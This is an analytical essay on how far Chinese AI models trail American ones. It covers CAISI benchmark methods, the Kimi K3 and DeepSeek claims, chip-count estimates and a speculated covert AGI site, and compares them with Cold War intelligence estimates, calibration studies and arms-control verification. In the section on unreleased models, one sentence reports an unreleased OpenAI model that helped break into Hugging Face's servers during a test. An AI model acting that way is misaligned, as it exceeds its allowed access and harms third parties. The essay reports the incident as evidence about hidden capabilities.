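Some of the shock came from many readers mistaking DeepSeek's figure for training V3, the model on which it built R1, for the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI. DeepSeek had put the training cost at about $5.6 million. It explained in its technical report that this covered only the final training run, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, and left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

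Observers underestimated DeepSeek before January, but within weeks many overestimated its efficiency, believing it had needed less money and hardware than it did.

Other Americans doubted the achievement itself. Warner asked whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says" and passed on a suggestion that China might be lying, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). The Cipher Brief reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said DeepSeek might have used distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. In April the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) concluded that DeepSeek appeared to have used stolen American technology and American chips.

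Researchers could check R1's ability within days because DeepSeek had published its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They could not check the budget or the chips this way. The charge of copying, if true, would not make R1 any less capable, but it bears on how well Chinese companies would do without American models to learn from.

### Eight months or two

The US government's own measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, a later DeepSeek model with public weights. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The lag looked more like two months on the tests DeepSeek chose.

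CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into scores. Every 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. CAISI calculates the lag in months by fitting one trend line to the scores of the best American models and another to those of the best Chinese models, then measuring how much later the Chinese line reaches the same score. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

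The size of the gap varied greatly between tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek may have trained its model to score highly on well-known public tests, which critics call "benchmaxxing". But the mathematics and science tests have also become too easy to separate the best models, since even much weaker ones get most answers right. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it probably did not pick them to embarrass DeepSeek.

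The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, on which Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI's figure for V4 is close to that average, so two organizations with different methods roughly agree about released models. Graylin, writing in the same spring, put the gap at two to three months and cited "recent market data" without explaining his calculation.

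### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a comparison of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's commanding lead was gone. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected such a model from China for another six months.

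Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese AI lagged American AI by six to eight months. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, a Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce article that quotes him, gives the lowest estimate of all in its headline.

Moonshot was more modest, admitting to a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the two leading American models, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. A week after the release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested K3's hacking ability and found it much worse than that of the best American models. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company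 network, against 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in a piece of browser software, K3 used none of them to gain full control of the target, while the best American models did so with 20 on average.

K3 therefore showed that Americans had underestimated Moonshot in coding and everyday use, where most customers would notice. The hacking tests, which were few and preliminary, gave no sign that Americans had underestimated it in hacking, a skill that matters more to a defense ministry than website design.

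Security officials at the American companies kept their estimates. That summer, on the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said the American lead was still six to nine months, and Sasha Baker of OpenAI guessed about six. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

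| Source | Date | Estimated Chinese lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| American executive quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP | April 2025 | Closer to 3 months than 18 | None given |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | 2–3 months | "Recent market data" |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public |
| Headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | After July 2026 | A couple of weeks | Kimi K3's results |
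| Anthropic and OpenAI officials, quoted by the Freeman Spogli Institute | Summer 2026 | 6–9 months, about 6 months | Company judgment |

### Why the figures differ

People who agree on every test score can still disagree about how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent analyst scaling01 points out that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose American models reached 100 points in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model reached 105 in September. The lag is eight months if measured from the weaker American model, four if measured from the stronger one, and six if measured from a straight line drawn between the two. Scaling01 prefers a line fitted to the data, which CAISI also uses.

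The measured gap also depends on the date, since it will be smaller on the day of a Chinese release than just after an American one. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building successors to the models that K3 had matched.

Many journalists report the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Futurism. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

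A gap of a few percentage points in test scores can be compatible with a lag of many months. On CAISI's science test, V4 got 10 percent of the questions wrong and GPT-5.5 got 4 percent wrong, so V4 scored six points lower but made two and a half times as many mistakes.

Benchmarks cannot measure how much Chinese progress depends on American models. Chhabra said that without distillation the American lead would be closer to 18 months, but he did not explain how Anthropic arrived at that figure. Graylin doubts that copying explains much, since about half of the world's AI researchers grew up and studied in China. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get through smuggling, distillation and espionage. They argue that, for a government considering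 an agreement, today's gap matters less than what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. If the Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, they would slow down too.

### Who gains from a high or a low figure

Chinese companies sell more if customers believe they have caught up, and a Chinese state newspaper has an obvious reason to report that the gap is at a record low. American companies can use a long lead to justify their prices and a short one to support their warnings that regulation would let China win. Graylin writes that the loudest believers in a decisive race are AI companies and investors who want lighter regulation and more government money.

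Opposing sides can also use the same estimate to support their policies. Graylin wants narrower export controls on chips and cites a gap of two to three months as evidence that the current controls don't work. Anthropic wants Washington to tighten the controls and can cite a lead of six to nine months as evidence that they work, but if the lead shrank to two months, it could call for tighter controls even more urgently. Graylin has interests of his own, having spent 35 years helping American companies build businesses in China.

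CAISI published enough of its method for others to test the same model themselves, which is a better reason to trust its figure than anything about its motives. Readers might suspect it of favoring American companies, because it is a government office whose mission includes securing American leadership in AI.

### Counting chips

China's chip output is harder to measure than the performance of its AI models, and estimates of it vary far more. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its best chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. By December, Bloomberg reported, White House officials had concluded that Huawei could make a few million in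 2026.

Those figures refer to different years, and some are forecasts of capacity while others are company plans. Counts of what Chinese factories can make will also be much lower than counts of what Huawei can assemble, because Huawei had a stockpile of dies made abroad. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had used front companies to get more than 2 million Ascend processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Each of Huawei's best chips uses two dies, so the stockpile alone was enough for up to a million chips.

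Even so, real output probably did not grow as fast as the official estimates did. The low estimate came from the official who enforced the export controls, and it suggested that they were working. The high one came as the White House was deciding to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, implying that little was left to protect. The bomber estimates had also tended to suit the military service that produced them.

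*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, gives the best-known estimate of how many smuggled chips reached China in 2024. Its range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Within that range, smuggling could be minor or could supply a large share of China's best hardware. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months despite the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May that there was no evidence of chip diversion, but his company had a strong interest in that being true.

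Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centers abroad, for example in Malaysia, so even a perfect count of the chips inside China would leave out some of the compute they use. The companies' behavior is also evidence of how much compute they have. Chhabra noted that the heads of Chinese AI companies keep complaining about a shortage, and that Zhipu and Moonshot struggled to meet demand for their new models in July 2026. Companies with plenty of hidden chips would be unlikely to turn away customers, unless the state had claimed those chips for something else.

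### What the intelligence agencies have to find out

In October 2024 President Joe Biden made foreign operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority. The order was mainly about counterintelligence and did not address how good the foreign models were. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published six months after R1, directed the intelligence agencies, together with the Energy Department and CAISI, to prioritize collecting and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. It also called for regular comparisons of how quickly the American military and its rivals were adopting AI.

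CAISI has orders to evaluate leading Chinese models, according to its parent agency, NIST. It tests models that companies have made available and is not an intelligence agency.

The public cannot see whether the agencies have followed these instructions well. The Cipher Brief's article, from early 2025, argued that the agencies still devoted most of their resources to traditional military threats, and that analysts had to clear bureaucratic hurdles before talking to American companies. Such conversations might have kept DeepSeek from surprising the agencies, since private analysts already knew about it.

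In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China the "most capable competitor" in AI and warns that other countries' progress is challenging American advantages. In their passage on AI, the agencies do not estimate how far behind China is or attach a confidence level to any judgment. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies gave AI much more prominence than in the two previous years.

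In 2025, American intelligence agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, Dawn reported. In 2026 they dropped the qualifier and wrote that China "aims to" displace the United States as leader by that year. The change may be harmless, because Chinese leaders have published the goal themselves, but the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq also turned a judgment into a flat statement.

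### Released and unreleased models

Chinese AI companies give American analysts far more to study than Soviet missile designers did. Anyone with enough hardware can download a model such as DeepSeek's V4 and examine it for as long as they like. CAISI ran V4 on rented machines and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Chinese companies also tend to publish detailed papers on how they built their models.

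American companies don't release the weights of their best models, so Chinese analysts have to test them through paid access. The dispute over distillation suggests that analysts can still learn a lot this way.

American testers can't measure a model that a company has not released. Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability. During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model helped break into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and outsiders learned of that model's abilities only because of the incident. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

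The real lag could therefore be longer or shorter than the public one. With a public lag of eight months, for example, the lag between internal models would be 11 months if American companies typically held a finished model for four months before release and Chinese companies for one. If those holding times were reversed, it would be five months.

Until now Chinese companies have had good commercial reasons to publish quickly. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a forum post about failed forecasts, notes that people who had underestimated Chinese AI were also surprised that it was open rather than secretive. Chhabra thinks this could change, because the Chinese government may eventually not want models that can hack its own infrastructure to circulate freely. If it then told companies to stop releasing their best models, American tests would show China falling behind even if it wasn't.

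### Beijing Military City

A few people have gone further and suggested where China might be hiding such work. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, discusses a huge military complex under construction in southwest Beijing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Webster thinks the complex probably contains a protected command center, as the Financial Times had reported, but suggests that it may partly, or even mainly, be cover for a giant data center.

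He points out that the site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Its official purpose would explain the guards. A nearby lake could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. Developers also prefer to train a large model on a single campus because sending data between distant sites slows the work.

Most of this evidence shows that the site would suit a hidden AI campus. A command center would also have guards, bunkers and a large area, so these features do little to favor one explanation over the other. Many other places in China would be suitable too. Even if China certainly had one hidden AI campus, and 50 secure sites were equally likely to hold it, each would have only a 2 percent chance before closer study.

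Webster acknowledges that he found no public evidence of large computing facilities in what he calls a preliminary and non-specialist review, and adds that a covert program would try to conceal them. Possible concealment is a fair reason not to dismiss the idea yet, especially while construction continues and computers might not have been installed. But it is not evidence for the idea, just as the empty monasteries of the 1950s were not evidence of hidden missiles.

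The choice of site is also open to doubt. A vast new military complex in the capital attracts foreign satellite surveillance, and journalists had already written about this one. A Chinese planner might prefer a site that looked civilian, as Biopreparat's did, such as one of China's many ordinary commercial data centers. In 2025, Strider, a private intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, listed the addresses and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centers, according to The Washington Times.

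China's stated plans do not support the idea of a secret AGI program either. According to Brookings, the Chinese government wants to spread AI through factories, hospitals and offices, and AGI is not its goal. Published plans are weak evidence about a secret one. But Americans who expect a secret program may be mirror-imaging, since an American commission urged Congress in 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.

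Electricity would be the most useful thing to check. Webster has in mind hundreds of thousands of chips or more, and each advanced chip needs over a kilowatt, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A campus with 300,000 chips would draw more than 300 megawatts, a thousand times as much as the centrifuge plant the National Research Council described, which could supply ten bombs a year. New high-voltage lines and substations on that scale would be strong evidence of a data center, as would lake water that stayed warmer in winter than similar lakes nearby. If the finished complex drew only enough power for offices and shelters, that would be strong evidence against a data center.

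An analyst could not tell from either sign what the computers were for, since an army also needs computers for logistics, code-breaking and simulations. To show that engineers there were training an advanced model, an analyst would need records of chip deliveries or of well-known researchers' movements, or testimony from someone who had worked inside.

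## What the cases share, and how failures are remembered

It will be years before anyone can judge how accurate the American estimates of Chinese AI are, but the outcomes of the older cases are known well enough to compare.

| Case | What analysts judged | Error | How visible the object was | How long the error lasted | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers | Future size | Overestimate | High, once aircraft could photograph factories | 3½ years (1955–58) | U-2 photographs, slow production |
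| Soviet ICBMs in the missile gap | Current and future size | Overestimate | High, once satellites could photograph launch sites | Nearly 4 years (1957–61) | Satellites, an agent in Moscow |
| Soviet medium-range missiles | Future size | Underestimate | High | 3 years (1960–63) | Photographs of new sites |
| Soviet ICBMs after the gap | Future size | Underestimate | High | Several years from 1963 | The growth of the force |
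| Biopreparat | Existence | Miss | Low, it looked like a vaccine industry | 16 years (1973–89) | A defector |
| Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 | Existence and progress | Miss | Low, partly hidden at an inspected site | About 10 years | Inspectors, after a war |
| Iraq's weapons in 2002 | Existence | False alarm | Low, supposedly hidden or mobile | About 2 years (2002–04) | An invasion and a search |

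The bomber and missile gap estimates exaggerated Soviet programs that existed, mainly because analysts projected them too far forward. In 2002, the question was whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction at all.

This difference affected how the errors ended. People could check a forecast of up to 500 missiles by mid-1961 when that date arrived, and if the missiles hadn't appeared, the forecasters had to explain why. The claim that weapons were hidden somewhere in Iraq had no such date, and inspectors could have searched for many more months without refuting it.

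The misses lasted longest, because nothing prompted anyone to check. The table probably understates how long misses last, since it can include only programs that someone has discovered. If a government ran a secret program in the 1970s and then closed it, historians may still not know.

The visibility of a weapons program only partly explains how accurate the estimates were. Satellites gave a fairly accurate count of Soviet medium-range launchers, but analysts still misjudged how many more the Soviet Union would build. Where photographs could not help, analysts relied on beliefs about what the rival wanted. They thought that Soviet leaders wanted a huge intercontinental force, that a nuclear power would not bother with biological weapons, and that Saddam Hussein would not endure sanctions unless he had weapons to hide. Such beliefs made some estimates too high and others too low, sometimes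 in the same year, so the cases give little support to the idea that intelligence services always err in the same direction.

### The rest of the record

These cases are famous because they went badly wrong, which makes them a poor sample of intelligence estimates. Alexander Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, spent several years in archives comparing how American, British, and West and East German intelligence tracked foreign nuclear programs during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while the continental European services were wrong half the time. He also reported that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He calls Iraq in 2002 a major exception.

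Israel's reactor at Dimona fits this pattern. According to the historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, also by Bollfrass, American officials learned of the reactor in the last months of 1960. That was more than five years after Israel had secretly committed itself to a nuclear program and at least two years after the digging began. West German intelligence did worse, and as late as 1985 had found no proof that Israel had nuclear weapons.

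Intelligence services can be right in more than 90 percent of their assessments and still be unlikely to detect a secret weapons program. Most countries have no nuclear weapons program in most years, and a service that reports this is right. Suppose, for illustration, that services make 1,000 assessments, 100 of them about countries with a secret program, and get 93 percent right. If underestimates are ten times as common as overestimates, about 64 of the 70 errors are underestimates. If all 64 concern countries with a secret program, the services got nearly two-thirds of those 100 assessments wrong, and those are the ones that matter most. Bollfrass's published percentages are consistent with this but don't show that it happened.

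### Too many predicted bombs, too little seen of the real ones

Other researchers have found mostly overestimates. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts since the start of the Cold War and concluded that most had been too pessimistic, as nuclear weapons consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. Independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. *Weapons grade* (Koch) reports that Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, examined American analyses of 16 countries thought to have sought the bomb and found that the United States had overestimated the capabilities of nine. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper also covering 16 countries, reported that overestimates were much more frequent than underestimates or correct estimates. It appears to be an earlier stage of the same research, so it adds little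 independent support.

These findings and Bollfrass's can both be true, partly because forecasting how many countries will want the bomb in ten years is different from estimating how far one country has got. Analysts can expect too many countries to start a program and still underestimate the progress of those that do.

The period matters too. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored almost 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent were correct, but the rate rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent in 1960. The percentages in the online appendix to Miller's article imply these totals:

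| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments clear enough to score | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 21 | 135 |
| Wrongly predicted proliferation | 18 | 8 |
| Wrongly predicted restraint | 4 | 13 |

In the late 1950s, analysts mostly erred by expecting countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden to acquire nuclear weapons. After 1960, they erred more often by expecting restraint, but the ratio was much lower than ten to one.

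The two researchers also count differently. Montgomery gives each country one verdict and includes only countries thought to have pursued weapons. Bollfrass counts individual estimates, so decades of correct reports about a country that never pursued them can outweigh one serious mistake.

Some of the disagreement is real, however, and a judgment about an estimate can change when new facts come out. Montgomery lists North Korea among the countries that the United States overestimated, while Bollfrass treats it as one that American intelligence underestimated. In 2010, Montgomery doubted the American claim that North Korea had a uranium enrichment program. That November, North Korean officials showed the visiting American scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant that they said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

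Vague wording makes scoring harder still. Miller had to leave out 54 assessments, about a fifth of the total, because analysts used words such as "could" or "might". In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, a CIA article later declassified, Abbot Smith admitted that he usually gave a "vague and unconvincing" answer when trainees asked him for the agencies' score.

### Did estimates lean toward hawkish presidents?

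If analysts tell a president what he already believes, their errors should follow his views. Latham tested this in *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* by comparing top-secret American reports on the Soviet nuclear arsenal with figures that became available after the Cold War. To measure how hawkish each president was, Latham compared the words in the president's defense speeches with those of the most liberal and most conservative members of Congress. He used only speeches from before the presidents received security clearance, so the secret reports could not have influenced them.

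Latham found that more hawkish presidents received higher estimates relative to the truth. Long-term forecasts followed the president's views more closely than short-term ones did, perhaps because analysts can more easily shade a number that nobody can check for years. The result held when he controlled for changes in CIA leadership and for relations with Moscow. Since only a few senior officials saw the reports, analysts were probably not inflating them to persuade Congress or the public. He suggests instead that intelligence directors feared for their jobs.

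The result deserves some caution. Only nine presidents held office during the Cold War, so one or two of them could account for much of the correlation. The missile gap doesn't fit the explanation well, because some of the highest estimates went to Eisenhower, who doubted them. Latham concedes that he can't completely rule out that tense relations produced both hawkish presidents and alarmed analysts.

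Pandering can also lower an estimate. During the Vietnam War, American officials expected to hear that their strategy was working. Latham recounts that a CIA analyst, Sam Adams, found captured documents indicating ten times as many guerrillas in one province as the official count, and that his superiors shelved his memo.

### How a failure becomes a rule of thumb

Most officials have not read studies of this kind and are more likely to remember Iraq, or whichever failure was in the news early in their careers.

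One reason for this is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1973 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read people lists of names in which one sex had slightly fewer names but more famous ones. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. Intelligence failures become famous through inquiries and news investigations, which, as Bollfrass points out, expose mistakes rather than ordinary competence. The experiment shows how memory can distort a judgment of frequency, but not how much this affects a government with files and specialists.

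People use historical analogies to decide what to do as well as what to expect. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that people learn most from events that they experienced firsthand early in their adult lives and that had large consequences for their country. They tend to remember what happened without looking closely at why, and then apply the lesson too widely. His evidence comes from many diplomatic cases, which he chose to illustrate the argument rather than to test it.

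Yuen Foong Khong tried to answer the objection that leaders choose analogies to justify decisions they have already made. For *Analogies at War* (1992), he used declassified records and interviews to study the American decisions to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. Officials used the same analogies in private as in public, which they would have had less reason to do if the analogies were only for show. The Korean War analogy also helped to explain which option President Lyndon Johnson chose. It suggested that the United States should send troops to stop aggression but avoid the heaviest attacks on the North, because the advance into North Korea had brought China into that war. A general wish to look tough would not explain why Johnson sent troops but limited the attacks.

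Even so, the choice of analogy may depend on what a person already believes. George Ball, who opposed the escalation in Vietnam, preferred to compare the war with the French defeat there in 1954. Officials can choose among the intelligence cases in the same way. An official who wants to dismiss an alarm can cite Iraq in 2002, while one who wants to act on it can cite Iraq in 1991.

Outside experts reason from the past too. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers have shared a view of nuclear history centered on the spread of weapons, and that this view limits the policies they can imagine. It may be one reason independent forecasters were even more pessimistic than the agencies.

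### Blame and the threshold for an alarm

Agencies also remember past failures because they fear being punished again. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe a cycle they call "accountability ping-pong". Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agency then issues warnings on weaker evidence and so raises more false alarms. When critics blame it for those, it demands more evidence and becomes more likely to miss the next threat.

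In signal detection terms, the agency is moving its threshold for reporting a program without getting any better at telling real programs from imaginary ones. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that repeated blame may even make the agency worse at this, because analysts put their effort into defending old judgments and into procedures that look responsible. They also expect an agency that fears blame to obscure its track record, since this gives critics less to attack.

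Tetlock and Mellers combine laboratory research on accountability with examples from recent politics, but they do not measure the cycle. They describe their curves of agency accuracy as speculative and write that nobody knows how accurate the agencies are or could become.

Cullen Nutt tested a similar idea on real cases by comparing American and Israeli judgments of two secret nuclear programs. Bakich (2019) summarizes and criticizes the study in *Article Review 119*. Israel missed Libya's program, which Libya agreed to give up in December 2003. According to Nutt, Israeli intelligence was then quicker to suspect Syria. The CIA had followed Libya's dealings closely, which Nutt attributes to the shock of September 2001, but after the Iraq error it was slow to conclude that Syria was building a reactor. The two services had very similar information about Syria before 2007.

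The comparison is useful because it holds the evidence roughly constant, but it covers only two countries and two programs. American agencies remained skeptical of reports linking Saddam Hussein to al-Qaeda, which Bakich offers as evidence that missing the September 2001 attacks had not made them generally readier to raise an alarm. American and British services had also been watching Libya's Pakistani supplier since at least 1996, so the attacks can't explain all of their interest.

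Miller's data are the best evidence that an agency can learn to judge more accurately, and not only change how readily it predicts a weapons program. When a country did move toward nuclear weapons, analysts had predicted it in 14 of 18 assessments (78 percent) in 1957–58 and 43 of 56 (77 percent) in 1960–66. When a country held back, they had wrongly predicted proliferation in 18 of 25 assessments (72 percent) in the first period but only 8 of 100 in the second. If they had just become more reluctant to predict proliferation, they should also have missed a larger share of the real cases, but that share barely changed.

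Miller credits the improvement to learning from early failures, and checked several other explanations. The improvement came before President Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority and before the test ban treaty of 1963. The Corona satellites mostly photographed other countries, and the senior board that approved the estimates had as many of its 1957 members in 1960 as in 1958. This evidence is consistent with learning but doesn't prove it. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* cites a 1960 "validity study" in which the CIA compared its 1958 estimate with what had happened since. Tetlock and Mellers recommend something close to this kind of checking in place of blame.

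### Overconfident officials and underconfident reports

Whether people give a warning matters, and so does how much confidence they attach to it. A person is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the things they call 70 percent likely turn out to be true.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The survey was part of their courses at four defense colleges and training schools, and in most groups over 90 percent took part. Officials estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the claim that NATO's members spent more on defense than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

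The officials were far too confident. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time. Some officials used words instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time.

Friedman scored each numerical answer by taking the probability the official gave, subtracting 1 if the statement was true or 0 if it was false, and squaring the result. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. Someone who says 90 percent and is right only 57 percent of the time averages about 0.35. The average official scored 0.28, so most would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. They knew which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

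They also tended to favor whatever claim the question proposed. Friedman asked half of a group how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average answers should have added up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions of this kind the sum averaged 110 percent. He suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. An analyst asked whether a rival has a secret program may therefore start out leaning slightly toward yes.

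David Mandel and Alan Barnes found the opposite bias in 2014. They scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government office that analyzed the Middle East, where analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability. The forecasts distinguished very well between events that happened and events that did not. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, since likely events happened more often than they predicted and unlikely ones less often.

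The two studies measured different things. Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone, often on subjects outside their specialty, and faced no consequences for being wrong. The Canadian analysts wrote about a region they knew and expected colleagues and readers to examine their work. They also chose which forecasts to make, whereas Friedman wrote the questions for his officials.

People are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which could explain part of the contrast. But Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence on the harder forecasts and on those that mattered more for policy, which looks more like caution in people who expect to be held to account. Neither study gives a general rule, and Friedman mentions a third study, of 99 American forecasts, that found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

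Correcting a bias therefore requires knowing which one is present. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock worry that constant warnings against overconfidence will push careful analysts further into underconfidence and make their reports less useful. Friedman found that two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, which was still worse than the score from answering 50 percent every time.

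Overconfident readers may also misuse an underconfident report. A minister can take a cautious "likely" to mean that the analysts have little evidence, and then trust a hunch that deserves less confidence than the report.

### The Yinhe

Governments that have been wrongly accused remember it too. In July 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents to Iran. China denied it. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which spent weeks at sea near the Persian Gulf because countries in the region would not let it dock. The two governments agreed on a search in the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi and Chinese officials opened the containers with American experts present. By early September they had established that the chemicals were not on board.

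China demanded an apology and compensation. Washington refused, saying it had acted in good faith on information from several sources. It never published that information, so outsiders still can't tell how the mistake happened.

For American officials, the Yinhe incident was one false alarm among many reports about weapons shipments, and few Americans remember it. In China it became a well-known example of American bullying. Chinese accounts often add that the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation, and give this as a reason China built its own system, though there is little public evidence of the cutoff.

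An accused government usually knows before anyone else whether a charge is false, so it learns something about the accuser even if no inspector comes. However, it can't easily tell an honest mistake from harassment. The Chinese government had good reason to trust the next American accusation less, but it doesn't seem to have turned against inspections in general. In 1997 it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into chemical plants. Governments may find it easier to accept an inspection by an international body than a search that follows one rival's accusation.

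### An empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In the late 1990s, American intelligence agencies watched thousands of North Koreans digging a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri, northwest of Pyongyang. Some analysts suspected it would hold a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, which would have broken a 1994 agreement to freeze the country's plutonium program. *The New York Times* reported the suspicion in August 1998, and members of Congress threatened to cut off money for the agreement.

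North Korea first demanded hundreds of millions of dollars for a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to admit an American team, and the United States promised more food aid, which American officials insisted was not a payment. In May the team found a large set of unfinished, mostly empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, and that its layout did not suit a reactor. A second visit a year later revealed no important change.

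The visits settled the alarm over North Korea, but inspectors in Iraq could not settle the one there in 2003. The charge against North Korea concerned one site and an object too big to hide from people inside that site. North Korea had months to remove equipment, but it could not easily have changed the shape of the tunnels. The American charges against Iraq covered the whole country and included things that could fit in a truck.

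Finding the tunnels empty revealed little about the rest of North Korea, and the team never established what the tunnels were for. At about that time, North Korea was getting centrifuge technology from Pakistan, which violated the spirit of the agreement. The United States did not accuse it of a secret enrichment program until 2002.

### What inspections add

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how states have checked compliance with agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian forces, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failure. These systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating and detected all of them.

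The IAEA's older, weaker system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, including in Iraq before 1991. Baker notes that the governments involved either abandoned their weapons programs or were discovered before they had a bomb.

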